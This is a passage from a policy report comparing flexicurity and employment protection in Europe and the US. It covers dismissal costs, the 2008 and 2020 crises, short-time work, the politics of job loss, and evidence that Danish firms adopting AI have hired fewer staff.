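A permanent contract can still end soon after it starts. An employer can dismiss a new worker without compensation during the trial period. For a clerk on €3,000 a month, a fair dismissal after nine months costs the insurer €1,480, against about €890 for letting a temporary contract lapse. The difference of about €600 is unlikely to change how long the company keeps her.

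Many jobs that would once have been temporary are probably still short. Many more permanent jobs have ended during the trial period since the reform, though some increase was inevitable because far more people were starting on permanent contracts.

Some jobs also appear to have become more stable. Adrjan, Jessen and Victoria-Lanzon (2026), cited by Georgieff, found that the Spanish restrictions led firms to provide more training, and a company has little reason to train a clerk it expects to lose within months. Permanent workers also build up service without having to be rehired, so dismissing them becomes a little more expensive each year. Jobs probably last somewhat longer on average than before, but the ten-point fall in the temporary share overstates the gain.

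Spain has not had a deep recession since the reform. In 2008, Spanish firms could lay off temporary workers almost for free. Firms now have fewer temporary workers, so the next large wave of layoffs would probably reach permanent workers with short service, because the cost of dismissal rises with each year worked. If AI reduced the need for claims clerks, firms would probably still dismiss the newest first.

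### What unions and the OECD conclude

TUAC argues that dualism comes from the gap between the protection of permanent and temporary workers, not from strict protection alone, and that governments should close the gap by restricting temporary contracts. It cites lower re-hiring pay after Italy's 2012 reform and a falling labour share after the Jobs Act as harms of loosening protection for permanent workers instead, and it considers Spain's 2021 reform a better model.

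The OECD has moved part of the way towards this. In 2015, its *Economic Policy Reforms 2015* advised Italy to shift protection from jobs to workers' incomes, and a working paper, *Labour market reform for more and better quality jobs in Italy*, predicted that the Jobs Act would reduce dualism if Italy overcame its old problem of enforcing reforms. Georgieff now argues that strict dismissal rules should be paired with strict limits on temporary hiring, though he still thinks that overly strict dismissal rules can produce a dualism that such limits struggle to remove.

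The evidence favours the unions on the narrow question of what reduces temporary work. Spain's temporary share stayed high for a decade after dismissal became cheaper, and fell quickly when the government restricted temporary contracts. Italy's temporary share rose from about 14% in 2015 to 17% in 2018, after the Jobs Act. Italy then restricted temporary contracts of more than 12 months, and the evidence suggests that temporary work fell as a result. The government relaxed the restriction in 2023.

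However, the OECD can fairly reply that Spain restricted temporary work after it had made dismissal cheaper, and that employers might never have accepted the 2021 agreement if an unfair dismissal had still cost 45 days' pay per year of service.

### Why the order mattered

Both countries passed their 2012 reforms during a recession. *Job Protection Deregulation in Good and Bad Times*, an International Monetary Fund paper on 26 advanced economies, found that loosening dismissal rules raises employment in an expansion but reduces it in a recession, when firms use the looser rules mostly to dismiss people.

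Support for people who lost their jobs was also weaker than in Denmark. Denmark had easy dismissal long before generous benefits, so Danish workers did not have to give up job protection in exchange for help that had not yet arrived. In Italy, permanent workers lost much of their protection in 2012, and in 2015 the OECD still described the safety net as fragmented.

The 2015 reform did better on benefits. Italy published the rules for a new unemployment benefit, NASpI, in the same issue of its official journal as the dismissal decree (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2015). The benefit started on 1 May, eight weeks after the new dismissal rules. NASpI can last up to two years, like the Danish benefit. For a clerk on €3,000 a month, it replaces about half of her pay at first and then falls month by month. The Danish benefit would replace about 83% of the same salary and stay at that level.

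Job services lagged further behind. The government created a national employment agency in September 2015 and closed it in 2024, but the regions kept running the job centres. Soldani, writing for the OECD in 2026, still recommends that Italy strengthen its public employment services, more than a decade after the Jobs Act made dismissal easier.

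## The 2008 crisis and the 2020 pandemic: job loss across whole economies

Italy and Spain made dismissal easier during a deep slump, when laid-off workers had few other jobs to go to. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used American earnings records to estimate how much pay men lost over the two decades after a mass layoff. The loss was equal to 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

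The 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic are the closest tests so far of correlated job loss, because millions of people needed work at the same time. They are imperfect tests for job loss from AI, because firms cut jobs mainly in response to falling demand, and much of the work returned once demand recovered.

### The price of losing a job in a slump

Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Their criteria for age, length of service and the size of a mass layoff were almost the same as in Bertheau and colleagues' study of Europe, but the main estimates cover only men. The comparison group was similar men who stayed with their employers in that year and the next two. They then added up the yearly gaps in earnings:

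lifetime loss = sum over 20 years of (gap in year n ÷ 1.05^(n − 1))

The division makes later losses count for less, because money in the future is worth less than money now. A gap of €10,000 in the eleventh year, for example, counts as about €6,100.

| US unemployment in the year of the layoff | Loss in years of old pay | Loss as a share of expected earnings over 20 years | Equivalent for a clerk on €36,000 |
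|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% | €38,000 |
| 5–5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% | €56,000 |
| 6–6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% | €57,000 |
| 7–7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% | €75,000 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% | €102,000 |

Men laid off in a recession lost 39% of their old pay in the first year, compared with 25% for men laid off in an expansion. Ten to 20 years later, the loss was still 15–20% for those laid off in a recession and about 10% for the others. The gap was largest for men in their twenties, who lost 4.0 years' pay if laid off in a recession and 1.7 if laid off in an expansion. More people also lose their jobs in recessions. The share of long-serving men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs rose from 1.9% in 1980 to 5.0% in 1983.

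Davis and von Wachter's exact figures are uncertain because they had to project losses beyond the tenth year and because recessions made up only 12% of the period they studied. They compared men who lost their jobs with men who all kept theirs at first, which makes the losses look larger. When the comparison group also includes men who left other firms, the estimates fall by about a quarter, which would still leave a wide gap between losses in good and bad years.

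Besides lost income, Davis and von Wachter review studies that found higher death rates among displaced workers, both in Pennsylvania and in Sweden and Norway, where generous welfare states did not remove the harm.

*The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, 2022) uses three decades of German records to show that displaced workers' losses nearly doubled in downturns there too, mainly because they moved to lower-paying firms. Differences in who gets laid off during a recession explain little of the increase. In a slump, the firms still hiring tend to pay less, so a worker who would have found another good employer in a boom takes a job at a lower-paying firm. People also spend longer out of work, and the longer they do, the lower their next wage.

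German unemployment insurance replaced only about 25% of the earnings that displaced workers lost, because it covers the months without work but not the lower wages afterwards. Danish benefits are more generous for low-paid workers, but they don't cover those lower wages either.

If insurers and banks all stopped hiring clerks, a laid-off insurance clerk would face much the same shortage of good employers as a worker laid off in a recession, even if national unemployment stayed low. Schmieder and colleagues also found that changes of occupation and industry did little to explain why laid-off workers' losses grow in recessions. That result is less reassuring for AI, which could shrink the clerk's occupation itself and make her experience worth less to any employer.

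### Denmark after 2008

Danish firms responded to the financial crisis mostly by cutting staff, as Denmark's easy dismissal rules would suggest. Torben Andersen's *A flexicurity labor market during recession* (IZA World of Labor) reports that Danish unemployment rose by 2.5 percentage points between 2008 and 2009, and by 4 points by 2010. That was almost double the average OECD increase, although unemployment stayed below the OECD average. Between 2008 and 2013, lower employment accounted for about 85% of the fall in labour input in both Denmark and the United States. The share was 58% in Italy and 53% in France, where firms relied more on shorter hours.

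Some of the rise was probably a correction after the boom, when wages were rising quickly and house prices were soaring.

Andersen argues that the length of unemployment matters more than the number of people who become unemployed, and Denmark did better on length. By 2012, people were leaving unemployment for work about as quickly as in 2004, an ordinary year. In 2013, spells of under three months accounted for close to 40% of all unemployment. Andersen describes this pattern, in which many people were out of work briefly instead of a few for years, as an implicit form of work-sharing. It depended on job openings, which appeared when firms that had shed staff hired again as orders recovered, and when people left their jobs or retired.

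*Flexicurity and the Economic Crisis 2008‑2009*, an OECD working paper, examined the same question over three decades, using records that link Danish private-sector workers to their employers. It found that firms' readiness to adjust their staff had hardly changed, while displaced workers' income losses had shrunk, mainly because people found new jobs faster. It found no strong sign that unemployment would stay high long after the slump, as it had after earlier recessions, but described this as an early judgement.

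In their seven-country study, Bertheau and colleagues found no such improvement in Danish earnings losses. The OECD paper's data end in the first years of the crisis and include the long fall in unemployment before 2008, when anyone would have found work more quickly, while the seven-country study also covers the slow recovery. The two studies may also differ in what they count as income and which people they follow.

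Christensen, Jonassen and Fallesen (2023), in *Income Developments in the Great Recession*, followed Danes aged 25 to 54 up to 2019 and found that the recession had a large and long-lasting negative effect on earnings, notably among the young. This is compatible with Andersen's more favourable account, because a young worker may find a job within three months and still spend years on a lower wage, as the men Davis and von Wachter studied did.

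The public cost of flexicurity in a slump is especially high in Denmark. Andersen notes that Danish public finances are the most sensitive in the OECD to changes in the economy. Denmark could cover the cost because it entered the crisis with sound finances.

### Halving the benefit period during the slump

Even so, Denmark cut its income support while unemployment was high. The 2010 reform halved the benefit period to two years and doubled the work needed to requalify, from 26 to 52 weeks within three years. Parliament delayed the change, assuming the economy would recover before people started to run out of benefits, but it had not recovered by then.

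CPH Post's *23,000 expected to lose unemployment benefits* (2013) reported in January that 23,000 people could lose their benefits in the first half of the year. The ministry had earlier estimated between 7,000 and 12,000. The government responded with temporary measures and then appointed a commission to redesign the system.

One measure was a temporary scheme that supported people in education or training. VIVE (2014), the Danish centre for social science research, surveyed people at risk of losing their benefits. Among those whose benefits ran out in March 2013, four in ten had a job by June and just over three in ten were in the temporary scheme. Almost a third of those with jobs were in "senior jobs", which municipalities provide for older people whose benefits have expired, so little more than a quarter of the whole group had found ordinary work.

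Supporters of the reform expected a shorter limit to make people look harder for work, and two evaluations disagree about how much it did. Jonassen (2014), in *Consequences of halving the unemployment benefits period*, studied 50,600 benefit periods among the first people to face the new limit. People became more likely to find work in the last three months of their benefits, but only 460 to 685 of them, about 1%, got a job sooner as a result. Others left the system for education or with no support. After two years, a smaller share of people with the short limit had found work than of people who could claim for longer.

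Hermansen (2015), in *Evaluering af dagpengereformen*, found a larger effect. People found work faster after about 40 weeks, and the expected time out of work fell by three to five weeks. He estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that the reform would eventually raise employment by 9,600 to 16,800 people, or up to half a percentage point. The results differ partly because Jonassen measured outcomes for the first people affected, in a weak labour market, while Hermansen used a model to estimate how faster job-finding would change long-run employment. Jonassen's result is probably more relevant when many people lose their jobs at once, since a shorter deadline cannot help much if there are few vacancies.

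The cut also revived the debate about what sustains the Danish model. Per Kongshøj Madsen, a Danish labour market professor, told Nordic Labour Journal's *Politics could pose a threat to Denmark's unique labour market model* that politicians were upsetting the balance between flexibility and security, noting that the benefit had fallen from 63% of the average industrial wage in 1980 to 47%. The fear is that workers with less security will demand longer notice or stricter dismissal rules. The Danish think tank CEPOS calls this speculation, because cuts to the benefit period since the 1990s have not led to stricter employment protection. CEPOS is right about the record so far, but a slump with much more long-term unemployment would be a harder test.

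### Germany: cutting hours instead of jobs

Germany's output fell further than America's in the financial crisis, but its employment fell much less. Burda and Hunt (2011) report in *What Explains the German Labor Market Miracle in the Great Recession?* that German GDP fell by 6.6% from peak to trough and employment by 0.5%, while American GDP fell by 4.1% and employment by 5.6%. Unemployment rose from 7.4% to 7.9% in Germany and from 4.5% to 10% in the United States.

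Two arrangements let German firms cut hours instead of jobs. The better known is short-time work, or *Kurzarbeit*, which Germany has had for about a century. A firm that can document a shortfall of orders applies to the employment office and agrees the plan with its works council, the body that represents its staff. The firm keeps everyone employed but cuts their hours and pay. It pays workers 60% of the take-home pay they lose, or 67% if they have children, and claims this money back from the unemployment insurance fund.

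Suppose a machinist takes home €2,000 a month and his factory halves his hours. He gets €1,000 for the hours he works and €600 for the hours he loses, so he keeps about 80% of his usual pay. The factory saves almost half his wage, keeps a trained worker and can restore his hours as soon as orders return.

The government made the scheme much more generous during the crisis. Firms could use it for up to 24 months instead of six, fewer workers had to be affected for a firm to qualify, and the state paid half the social insurance contributions in some cases. Agency workers could join from March 2009. The hours cut under the scheme in 2009 equalled about 400,000 full-time jobs, or 1% of total employment. That figure overstates the number of jobs the scheme saved, because firms would have kept some of these workers without a subsidy.

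The other arrangement is the working-time account, which covered 48% of German workers in 2005, up from 33% in 1998. In busy periods, the machinist works extra hours without extra pay, and the factory records them as a credit, which it must repay with shorter hours on full pay, usually within about 30 weeks. Suppose he has built up 100 extra hours and earns €20 an hour, with a 25% premium for overtime. If the factory lays him off, it has to pay him €2,500 for those hours. It can instead cut his week by ten hours for ten weeks at his usual pay, which uses up the credit at a cost of €2,000. By then new orders may be close enough that laying him off and rehiring later would not be worth the cost.

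A labour court ruling in November 2007 strengthened this effect by barring employers from laying off a worker while any colleague in the same job still had a credit in their account.

The average German worker worked 41.3 fewer hours in 2009 than in 2008, a drop of 3.1%. Burda and Hunt break this drop into its components.

| Source of the cut | Hours per worker | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
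| Short-time work | 13.4 | 32% |
| Shorter standard week | 10.1 | 24% |
| Less overtime | 7.9 | 19% |
| More part-time workers | 7.5 | 18% |
| Using up working-time accounts | 7.0 | 17% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because workers took less holiday, which raised their hours slightly.

Short-time work alone does not explain the result. Firms used it about as much in the milder recession of 1973–75, when German employment fell by 4.3%. Burda and Hunt attribute around 40% of the expected job losses that did not happen to the boom before the crisis, and another 20% to slow wage growth. Firms had doubted that the boom would last and hired too few people, so they had fewer to let go. Burda and Hunt could not quantify the causes of the remaining 40%, but think that working-time accounts contributed, as did firms' fear that they would struggle to replace skilled staff.

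Germany preserved jobs best in manufacturing, where orders had collapsed along with world trade. Based on past patterns, manufacturing employment should have dropped by about 16% between 2008 and 2009, but it dropped by less than 4%. Exporters could reasonably expect foreign customers to return, and those customers did return. But keeping staff lowered hourly productivity, which fell by about 4% in Germany while it rose in the United States.

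### Wage subsidies, dismissal bans and layoffs in 2020

When the pandemic closed much of the economy, Denmark also paid firms to keep their staff, in addition to relying on flexicurity. The state covered 75% or 90% of wage costs, up to a cap, for firms that would otherwise have laid people off, and workers received their normal pay. For a salaried clerk on 40,000 kroner a month, the state would have paid 30,000. It also compensated firms for fixed costs if their turnover fell by at least 30%.

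Andersen reports in a later article for IZA World of Labor that the scheme covered about 15% of private employees at its peak in 2020. Danish GDP fell by 6.6% in the second quarter, but unemployment rose much less than would be expected from a fall that size. About 90% of the people on the scheme in April were in work in October, which is close to normal because some people always retire, fall ill or change jobs. Public debt rose from 33% to about 42% of GDP, which was still low by European standards. There is no comparison group of similar workers without the subsidy, so nobody can say how many would have found work anyway.

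Italy and Türkiye went further and banned dismissals. In March 2020, Italy stopped employers from dismissing anyone for economic reasons. It paid for idle workers' wages through its short-time scheme and lifted the ban in stages between June and October 2021. Türkiye's ban ran from April 2020 to June 2021. It still allowed dismissal for misconduct and let employers put staff on unpaid leave, with a small payment from the state. The two bans were unusual enough to cause a visible spike in the OECD's average score for dismissal rules in 2021, as Georgieff points out.

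The bans on dismissals protected permanent jobs, but they did little for anyone else and did not make firms hire. At the end of 2020, Italy had about 440,000 fewer people in work than a year earlier. The number of permanent employees had grown by around 160,000, while the number of temporary employees had fallen by about 390,000 and the number of self-employed by 210,000. Firms let temporary contracts run out, much as Spanish firms had done in 2008. In Türkiye, the average number of people in work fell by about 1.3 million in 2020, yet the unemployment rate also fell because many of those people stopped looking for a job.

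Germany relied on short-time work again in 2020. About 6 million people were on it in April, roughly four times the 2009 peak. Unemployment rose from 5% to about 6.4%.

The United States let firms lay people off and increased support for those who lost their jobs. Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July 2020, so many low-paid workers received more than they had earned. Unemployment rose from 3.5% in February to 14.8% in April, a far bigger increase than anywhere in Europe. But about four in five of those unemployed in April had been laid off in what they or their employers expected to be a temporary layoff. The rate fell to 6.7% by December and returned to 3.5% by the middle of 2022. Germany's rate took about two years to return to 5%, a similar period, although it had risen far less.

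The American comparison with 2008 is more informative, because the dismissal rules were the same in both crises. After the financial crisis, unemployment took more than seven years to fall from its peak of 10% to 4.5%. After the pandemic, it fell from a higher peak to a lower rate in a little over two years. Bigger benefits and heavy public spending helped in 2020, as did the kind of shock, since restaurants and shops could reopen and call back the same people. Early in the pandemic, von Wachter (2020) used evidence from past recessions to warn in *Lost Generations* that job losers could face lower earnings and higher mortality for decades. That danger applied mainly to workers who never got their old jobs back, a smaller share of job losers than in an ordinary recession.

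### When the work does not come back

All of these job-retention schemes, including Germany's in 2009, rest on the assumption that the firm will need its workers again. When it does, the schemes are good value. The worker avoids years of lower pay, the firm avoids the cost of hiring and training someone new, and the state stops paying when orders recover. Otherwise, the state pays to delay a layoff that happens anyway.

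The best German evidence on firms with lasting problems comes from the former East Germany. After unification, its factories could not compete, and many firms used a special form of short-time work for restructuring companies, which kept workers on the payroll at zero hours. Burda and Hunt describe the use of this scheme in the early 1990s as massive, but it did not save most of the jobs. Eastern manufacturing collapsed, and employment across Germany fell by about 4% between early 1991 and late 1993, while hours per worker hardly changed. Burda and Hunt link the steady hours to the end of the policies that had held hours down in the east. This case is extreme, because a whole economy lost its markets almost overnight, but it is closer to a permanent fall in demand for a type of worker than anything in 2009. By 2009, the scheme accounted for only 8.6% of short-time payments.

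An insurer that replaces claims clerks with software would have trouble qualifying for ordinary short-time work, because it sells as many policies as before and has no shortfall of orders to document. Suppose the government changed the rules so that the insurer could put a clerk on zero hours. If she normally takes home €2,000 a month, a year of support at the 60% rate would cost €14,400, plus her social insurance contributions. German unemployment benefit replaces pay at the same rate, so the public would pay about as much either way. But on unemployment benefit she would have to look for work, while on short-time work she would be waiting for a job that no longer exists.

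Delay can still be worth paying for if the labour market improves in the meantime. Davis and von Wachter found that workers lose an average of 1.6 years of pay if they are laid off when unemployment is 5%, and 2.5 years if it is 9%. Delaying the clerk's dismissal until unemployment had fallen from 9% to 5% could therefore save her about €32,000, even if her job disappeared in the end. If AI were still spreading through other insurers and banks, the same delay would hurt her, because thousands of other clerks would have taken the remaining vacancies before she started looking.

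It would be hard to know in advance which of these situations she was in. Andersen says that Denmark's pandemic schemes had a "status quo bias" and that it was essential to phase them out as the economy reopened. The sectors that the pandemic hit hardest in Denmark were often already losing jobs, including some whose work was easy to automate. Subsidies in those sectors risked keeping people in jobs that would have disappeared anyway. Denmark limited that risk by withdrawing general support within months, which it could do because the government decided when shops and restaurants reopened. An insurer may never need its clerks back, so there is no similar date for ending support. A subsidy of this kind would therefore need a fixed end date and would have to pay for job search or training while it lasted.

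## Job loss, voting and public support for each system

People whose jobs disappear for good may vote in anger. Flexicurity and employment protection are both meant to give workers some security, so both should limit that anger. The evidence that they do is stronger for unemployment benefits than for dismissal rules, and it is weakest for people who still have a job but fear losing it to a machine.

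### Robots, layoffs and the radical right

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voting in Western Europe between the late 1990s and 2016. A person's current job can understate their exposure to automation, because a factory worker displaced by a robot may become a janitor and then appear safe. They therefore estimated which job each survey respondent would probably have held before robots spread, based on age, sex, education and region. They combined this estimate with how easily a machine could do the job and how fast the country was installing robots.

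People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. That gap is large relative to average support in the sample, which was about 5%. The difference between the most and least exposed people was just over 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 and up to 6.5 points in the north of France in 2002.

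The result held after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigration, traditional values, fear of losing status and globalisation. But the measure depends on traits such as sex and education. If something else was pushing less educated men towards the radical right in countries that were installing robots quickly, it would look like an effect of robots. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

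Most workers exposed to automation do not lose their jobs. Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan (2024), in *Does automation increase support for the far right?*, cite British research in which 64.5% of people in routine jobs stayed in routine work throughout the study and only 3.4% ended up unemployed. They also describe Kurer's study of Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, in which workers who lost or left routine jobs leaned towards left-wing parties but were 6% to 15% more likely not to vote. Those who kept their routine jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right. This is a problem for flexicurity, which spends most of its money on dismissed workers.

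The Swedish evidence relates more directly to actual job loss. The Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party, rose from 2.9% of the vote in 2006 to 12.9% in 2014. *Economic Losers and Political Winners* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2019) links this rise to two events. From 2006, a centre-right government cut taxes on earnings and reduced benefits, so the incomes of people without steady work stagnated. The financial crisis then made steady jobs less secure, especially those easiest to automate.

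Using records on the whole adult population, they found that the party did better in the municipalities and neighbourhoods that these events had hurt most, even after allowing for immigration, crime and local politics. Living near more immigrants was not by itself associated with more support for the party. But after the benefit cuts, its support rose sharply among voters who already held strong anti-immigration views.

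The published version of the study, *Economic and Social Outsiders but Political Insiders* by Dal Bo, Finan and colleagues, puts less weight on the cuts and the crisis. It emphasises a broader group of marginalised people with weak ties to work or to a traditional family, and finds more support for the party where more of them live. This is a weaker claim because it does not show that losing a job changed anyone's vote. Dehdari, whose work the 2019 draft cites, provides better evidence on this. He found that layoff notices to low-skilled native workers during the crisis raised the party's vote share in the neighbourhoods where those workers lived.

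Some Swedish scholars argue that insecurity cannot be a major cause of the party's rise, because people who are unemployed, on disability insurance or on long-term sick leave make up less than half of its voters. This overlooks people who have jobs but fear losing them. Still, a good record on displaced workers may count for little politically, since the party kept growing even though Sweden's displaced workers had small losses and its dismissal rules were strict.

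AI may not affect voting the way robots have. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, found that AI adoption raised the Democratic vote share in the 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections, partly because local economies improved. AI had displaced few workers by then. The finding suggests that voters respond to changes in local jobs and pay, whatever the technology.

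### Whether benefits and dismissal rules calm voters

Benefits replace part of the income lost with a job, and dismissal rules make losing the job less likely. Either could weaken the link between unemployment and radical voting. Vlandas and Halikiopoulou (2018), in *Does unemployment matter?*, tested both using national elections in 24 European countries between 1991 and 2013. On average, unemployment was not linked to the far-right vote. Higher unemployment was linked to a larger far-right vote only where benefits replaced a small share of pay.

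Vlandas and Halikiopoulou found the same pattern among individuals in *Welfare state policies and far right party support*, a later survey study of 14 Western European countries. They estimated that where benefits were lowest, an unemployed person had an almost 25% chance of voting for the far right, compared with less than 15% for someone in work. Where benefits were highest, the two groups' chances were indistinguishable.

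The results for dismissal rules conflict. In the 2018 study, strict rules weakened the effect of unemployment only in countries with few foreign-born residents. In Vlandas and Halikiopoulou's 2016 working paper on European Parliament elections, the rules mattered only where benefits were low. In the survey study, both permanent and temporary workers were less likely to vote for the far right in countries with stricter rules. The union body TUAC argues that employment protection supports democratic stability. The survey result is the best evidence for that, but the study compares only 14 countries, which differ in many other ways.

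The same weakness affects part of the case for benefits. When Vlandas and Halikiopoulou compared each country only with itself over time, higher benefits were still associated with fewer far-right votes, but they no longer found that benefits weakened the effect of unemployment on those votes. Other differences between countries may explain why unemployment has a weaker effect where benefits are generous.

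Foster and Frieden have done more to separate these explanations. An early draft of their study, *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, examined 189 elections in 17 countries between 1990 and 2017 and counted populist parties of both the left and the right. In a country that spent one standard deviation more on labour market programmes, populists would be expected to win 7.2% of the vote instead of 10.5%. Within countries, populists also gained votes when a government cut spending and lost votes when it spent more. The published version covers 134 elections up to 2021 and reaches the same conclusion, according to King's College London's *Could better welfare support curb rise of populism?* (2026). The link was particularly strong among the long-term unemployed and current or former union members.

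Foster and Frieden do not claim to have proved cause and effect, because many of the same conditions affect both a government's spending and its election results. For example, a government might cut benefits during a debt crisis that would have angered voters anyway.

Their most awkward result for Denmark is that only income support had this link with voting, while spending on training, job search and hiring subsidies had none. In the seven-country study, those active programmes were associated with smaller earnings losses, so the part of flexicurity that most helps displaced workers' pay may be the least effective at keeping their votes. In *Preferred policy responses to technological change*, Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues similarly expect workers who see technology as a threat to want more compensation and less investment in skills.

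Poli points out in *From Market Europe to Protective Europe* that populists' share of the vote in the European Union has risen from about 12% to almost 30% since 2010, even while the EU greatly extended its social policy. This is a reason to be cautious about expecting EU programmes to win voters back, but it does not test whether unemployment benefits reduce support for populists. National governments set those benefits, and many made them less generous. Foster and Frieden calculate that a single person on the average wage in the EU would have received about 43% of previous earnings after 18 months out of work in 2001, and 31% in 2018.

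*Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) pooled 20 waves of an international survey and found that workers exposed to technological change were more likely to vote for the mainstream left and for right-wing populists. Early retirement benefits, public services and labour market rules made little difference to these voting patterns. Where spending and regulation did matter, exposed workers were more likely to vote for populists of the left and right. Jacobs and colleagues quote Gingrich's explanation that "affected workers face the risk of losing both income and status".

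Gingrich's result is compatible with the work on benefits because the two concern different people. Benefits seem to matter to someone who is unemployed and short of money. A claims clerk who still has her job but now mostly checks the software's output has lost no income that a benefit could replace. Gingrich also thinks that social programmes have probably prevented much radicalisation after economic shocks, and that cutting them may provoke a backlash.

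Evidence from different countries, periods and methods supports fairly well the claim that generous benefits limit radical voting among the unemployed. Evidence that strict dismissal rules do the same is not yet consistent. Nobody has shown that either system calms employed people who fear automation.

### Insiders and outsiders

Public support for each system also depends on who expects to need it. The political scientist David Rueda divides workers into insiders, who have secure permanent jobs, and outsiders, who are unemployed or in insecure work. Insiders want to keep the rules that protect them from dismissal. They have less reason to pay for benefits and training, which they expect others to use more. Because insiders are better organised, social democratic parties and unions tend to put them first.

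Dismissal rules could shape support for benefits, because easy dismissal gives Danes with good jobs a reason to support generous ones. Suppose a benefit is worth €24,000 to someone who loses her job and costs each worker €400 a year in tax. In the seven-country study, mass layoffs hit 2.8% of Danish workers and 0.7% of comparable French workers a year. The benefit is then worth €672 a year on average to the Danish worker, who gains from the scheme, and €168 to the French worker, who loses. Cautious people would pay somewhat more than these amounts for peace of mind.

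Italy does not fit this pattern. Its mass layoff rate was even higher, at 3.4%, which would make the benefit worth €816, yet its support for unemployed people was weak for decades. Large Italian firms could use the state's short-time scheme, so their workers may have seen little need for other support.

Other evidence for the theory is stronger. In the Swedish study, outsiders and people in steady but easily automated jobs made up about half of the population but only 30% of local politicians outside the Sweden Democrats, according to ProMarket. The traditional left parties represented them no better. These two groups made up over 60% of the Sweden Democrats' politicians. A party that speaks for outsiders can therefore grow when the left mostly recruits people whose jobs are safe. Italy's failed referendum on dismissal rules may also fit the theory, since long-serving staff who had kept their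 old rights had little to gain from it.

But insiders do not always act against outsiders. Spanish unions, whose members are mostly permanent staff, agreed to the 2021 limits on temporary contracts. If AI makes their jobs less secure, insiders could come to want what outsiders want. It is unclear whether they would demand better benefits or stricter dismissal rules.

### What holds the Danish bargain together

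Danish unions have accepted easy dismissal for over a century, partly because they have had a large stake in the support that laid-off workers receive. About two thirds of Danish employees belong to a union. The unions have ties to the unemployment insurance funds, so workers who wanted insurance often joined both. As a result, some union members have been laid off or expect to be, which gives unions a reason to fight for benefits as well as for people still in work.

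Several changes have weakened this arrangement. Fewer workers now belong to an insurance fund. Municipalities took over full responsibility for employment services in 2009, and Larsen reports that the unions are still upset about losing influence. Automation could weaken the arrangement further. Anelli and co-authors found that, in 15 Western European countries between 2002 and 2018, union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots because jobs moved from industries with strong unions to industries without them.

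Flexicurity also depends on employers accepting the taxes that fund it. Firms that often need to change their staff benefit from paying somewhat higher taxes in return for cheap dismissals, but firms that rarely dismiss anyone end up paying for other firms' layoffs. If a few industries, such as insurance and banking, were responsible for most AI layoffs, employers elsewhere might object to sharing the cost. Blanchard and Tirole's layoff tax would address that objection, but it would also make dismissal more expensive.

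The bargain also depends on people with jobs believing that unemployed people are really looking for work, and job-search requirements exist partly to reassure them. When that belief weakens, voters may support benefit cuts. This suspicion often falls on immigrants. Vlandas and Halikiopoulou describe research on "selective solidarity", in which people with strong anti-immigrant attitudes support redistribution only when it goes to the native-born.

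According to Larsen, a new Danish work duty, aimed mainly at immigrants, requires some people on the lowest benefits to do up to 37 hours a week of work placements, language lessons and job search. They receive at least 6,789 kroner a month before tax, less than a third of the maximum unemployment benefit. A wave of AI layoffs might make voters less suspicious of people on benefits, because it is hard to call thousands of experienced clerks lazy when they all lose their jobs in the same year. But voters who sympathise with those clerks would not necessarily sympathise with a recent immigrant who has never worked in Denmark.

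Flexicurity has not kept anti-immigration parties small. The Danish People's Party won 12% of the vote in 2001, when unemployment was low and benefits lasted longer than they do now. It won 21% in 2015 and became the second-largest party in parliament, after helping to pass the 2010 benefit cut. Its vote fell below 9% in 2019, after the Social Democrats had adopted much of its immigration policy. The radical right is also strong in France, Italy and Germany, which have stricter dismissal rules. Carbonell, Kocsis and Schaumann (2026) found that anti-establishment parties were still growing across Europe two years after the 2024 European elections. In Denmark, pressure from such parties has so far changed who receives support and how much, but not the easy dismissal rules.

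## Denmark since 2023: what happened in firms that adopted AI

Danish firms that started using AI in 2023 have since grown more slowly than similar firms that did not use it. The slower growth came from hiring fewer people, not from laying more people off. This is the main finding of *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from the Danish central bank and the most detailed evidence so far on how firms adjust to AI under flexicurity. The finding fits poorly with flexicurity, because most of its support starts when somebody loses a job.

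### Comparing each firm with its own past

Statistics Denmark surveys firms every year about their use of technology. Other EU countries run the same survey, but the EU's statistics office dropped the AI questions in 2022 and only Denmark kept asking them, so Danish data can show which firms first used AI in 2023. Bonin and colleagues linked the survey answers to a register of every wage payment in the country. *Prompting Change* (2026), a set of slides from an earlier stage of the project, gives the linked sample as 4,468 firms with about 750,000 workers.

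The study focuses on firms that adopted AI in 2023 because employment changes slowly and later adopters have had little time to show an effect. By 2025, AI was also so common that the remaining non-users were no longer a fair comparison group.

Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and to employ more graduates, so comparing their size with that of other firms would say little. The researchers instead worked out the path each firm's employment was on in 2021 and 2022, extended that path forward and measured how far the firm fell below it. They then compared adopters with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use:

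effect = adopters' gap from their own trend − non-users' gap from their own trend

Suppose an insurance broker had 40 staff at the start of 2023 and had been growing by 5% a year. On that trend, it would have 46 staff by the end of 2025. If it has 39 instead, it is 15% below trend but only one person smaller than when it started. If eight people left each year by choice, the broker would have needed 30 recruits over the three years to reach 46, but only 23 to end up with 39. It could therefore fall 15% below trend by hiring seven fewer people, without dismissing anyone.

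### Fewer recruits at small firms

| Group | Employment compared with trend |
|---|---|
| All 2023 adopters, after two years | About 6% below |
| All 2023 adopters, late 2025 | About 11% below |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, late 2025 | About 15% below |
| Larger adopters, late 2025 | On trend |
| AI-exposed occupations at adopters | About 25% below |
| Other occupations at adopters | About 7% below |

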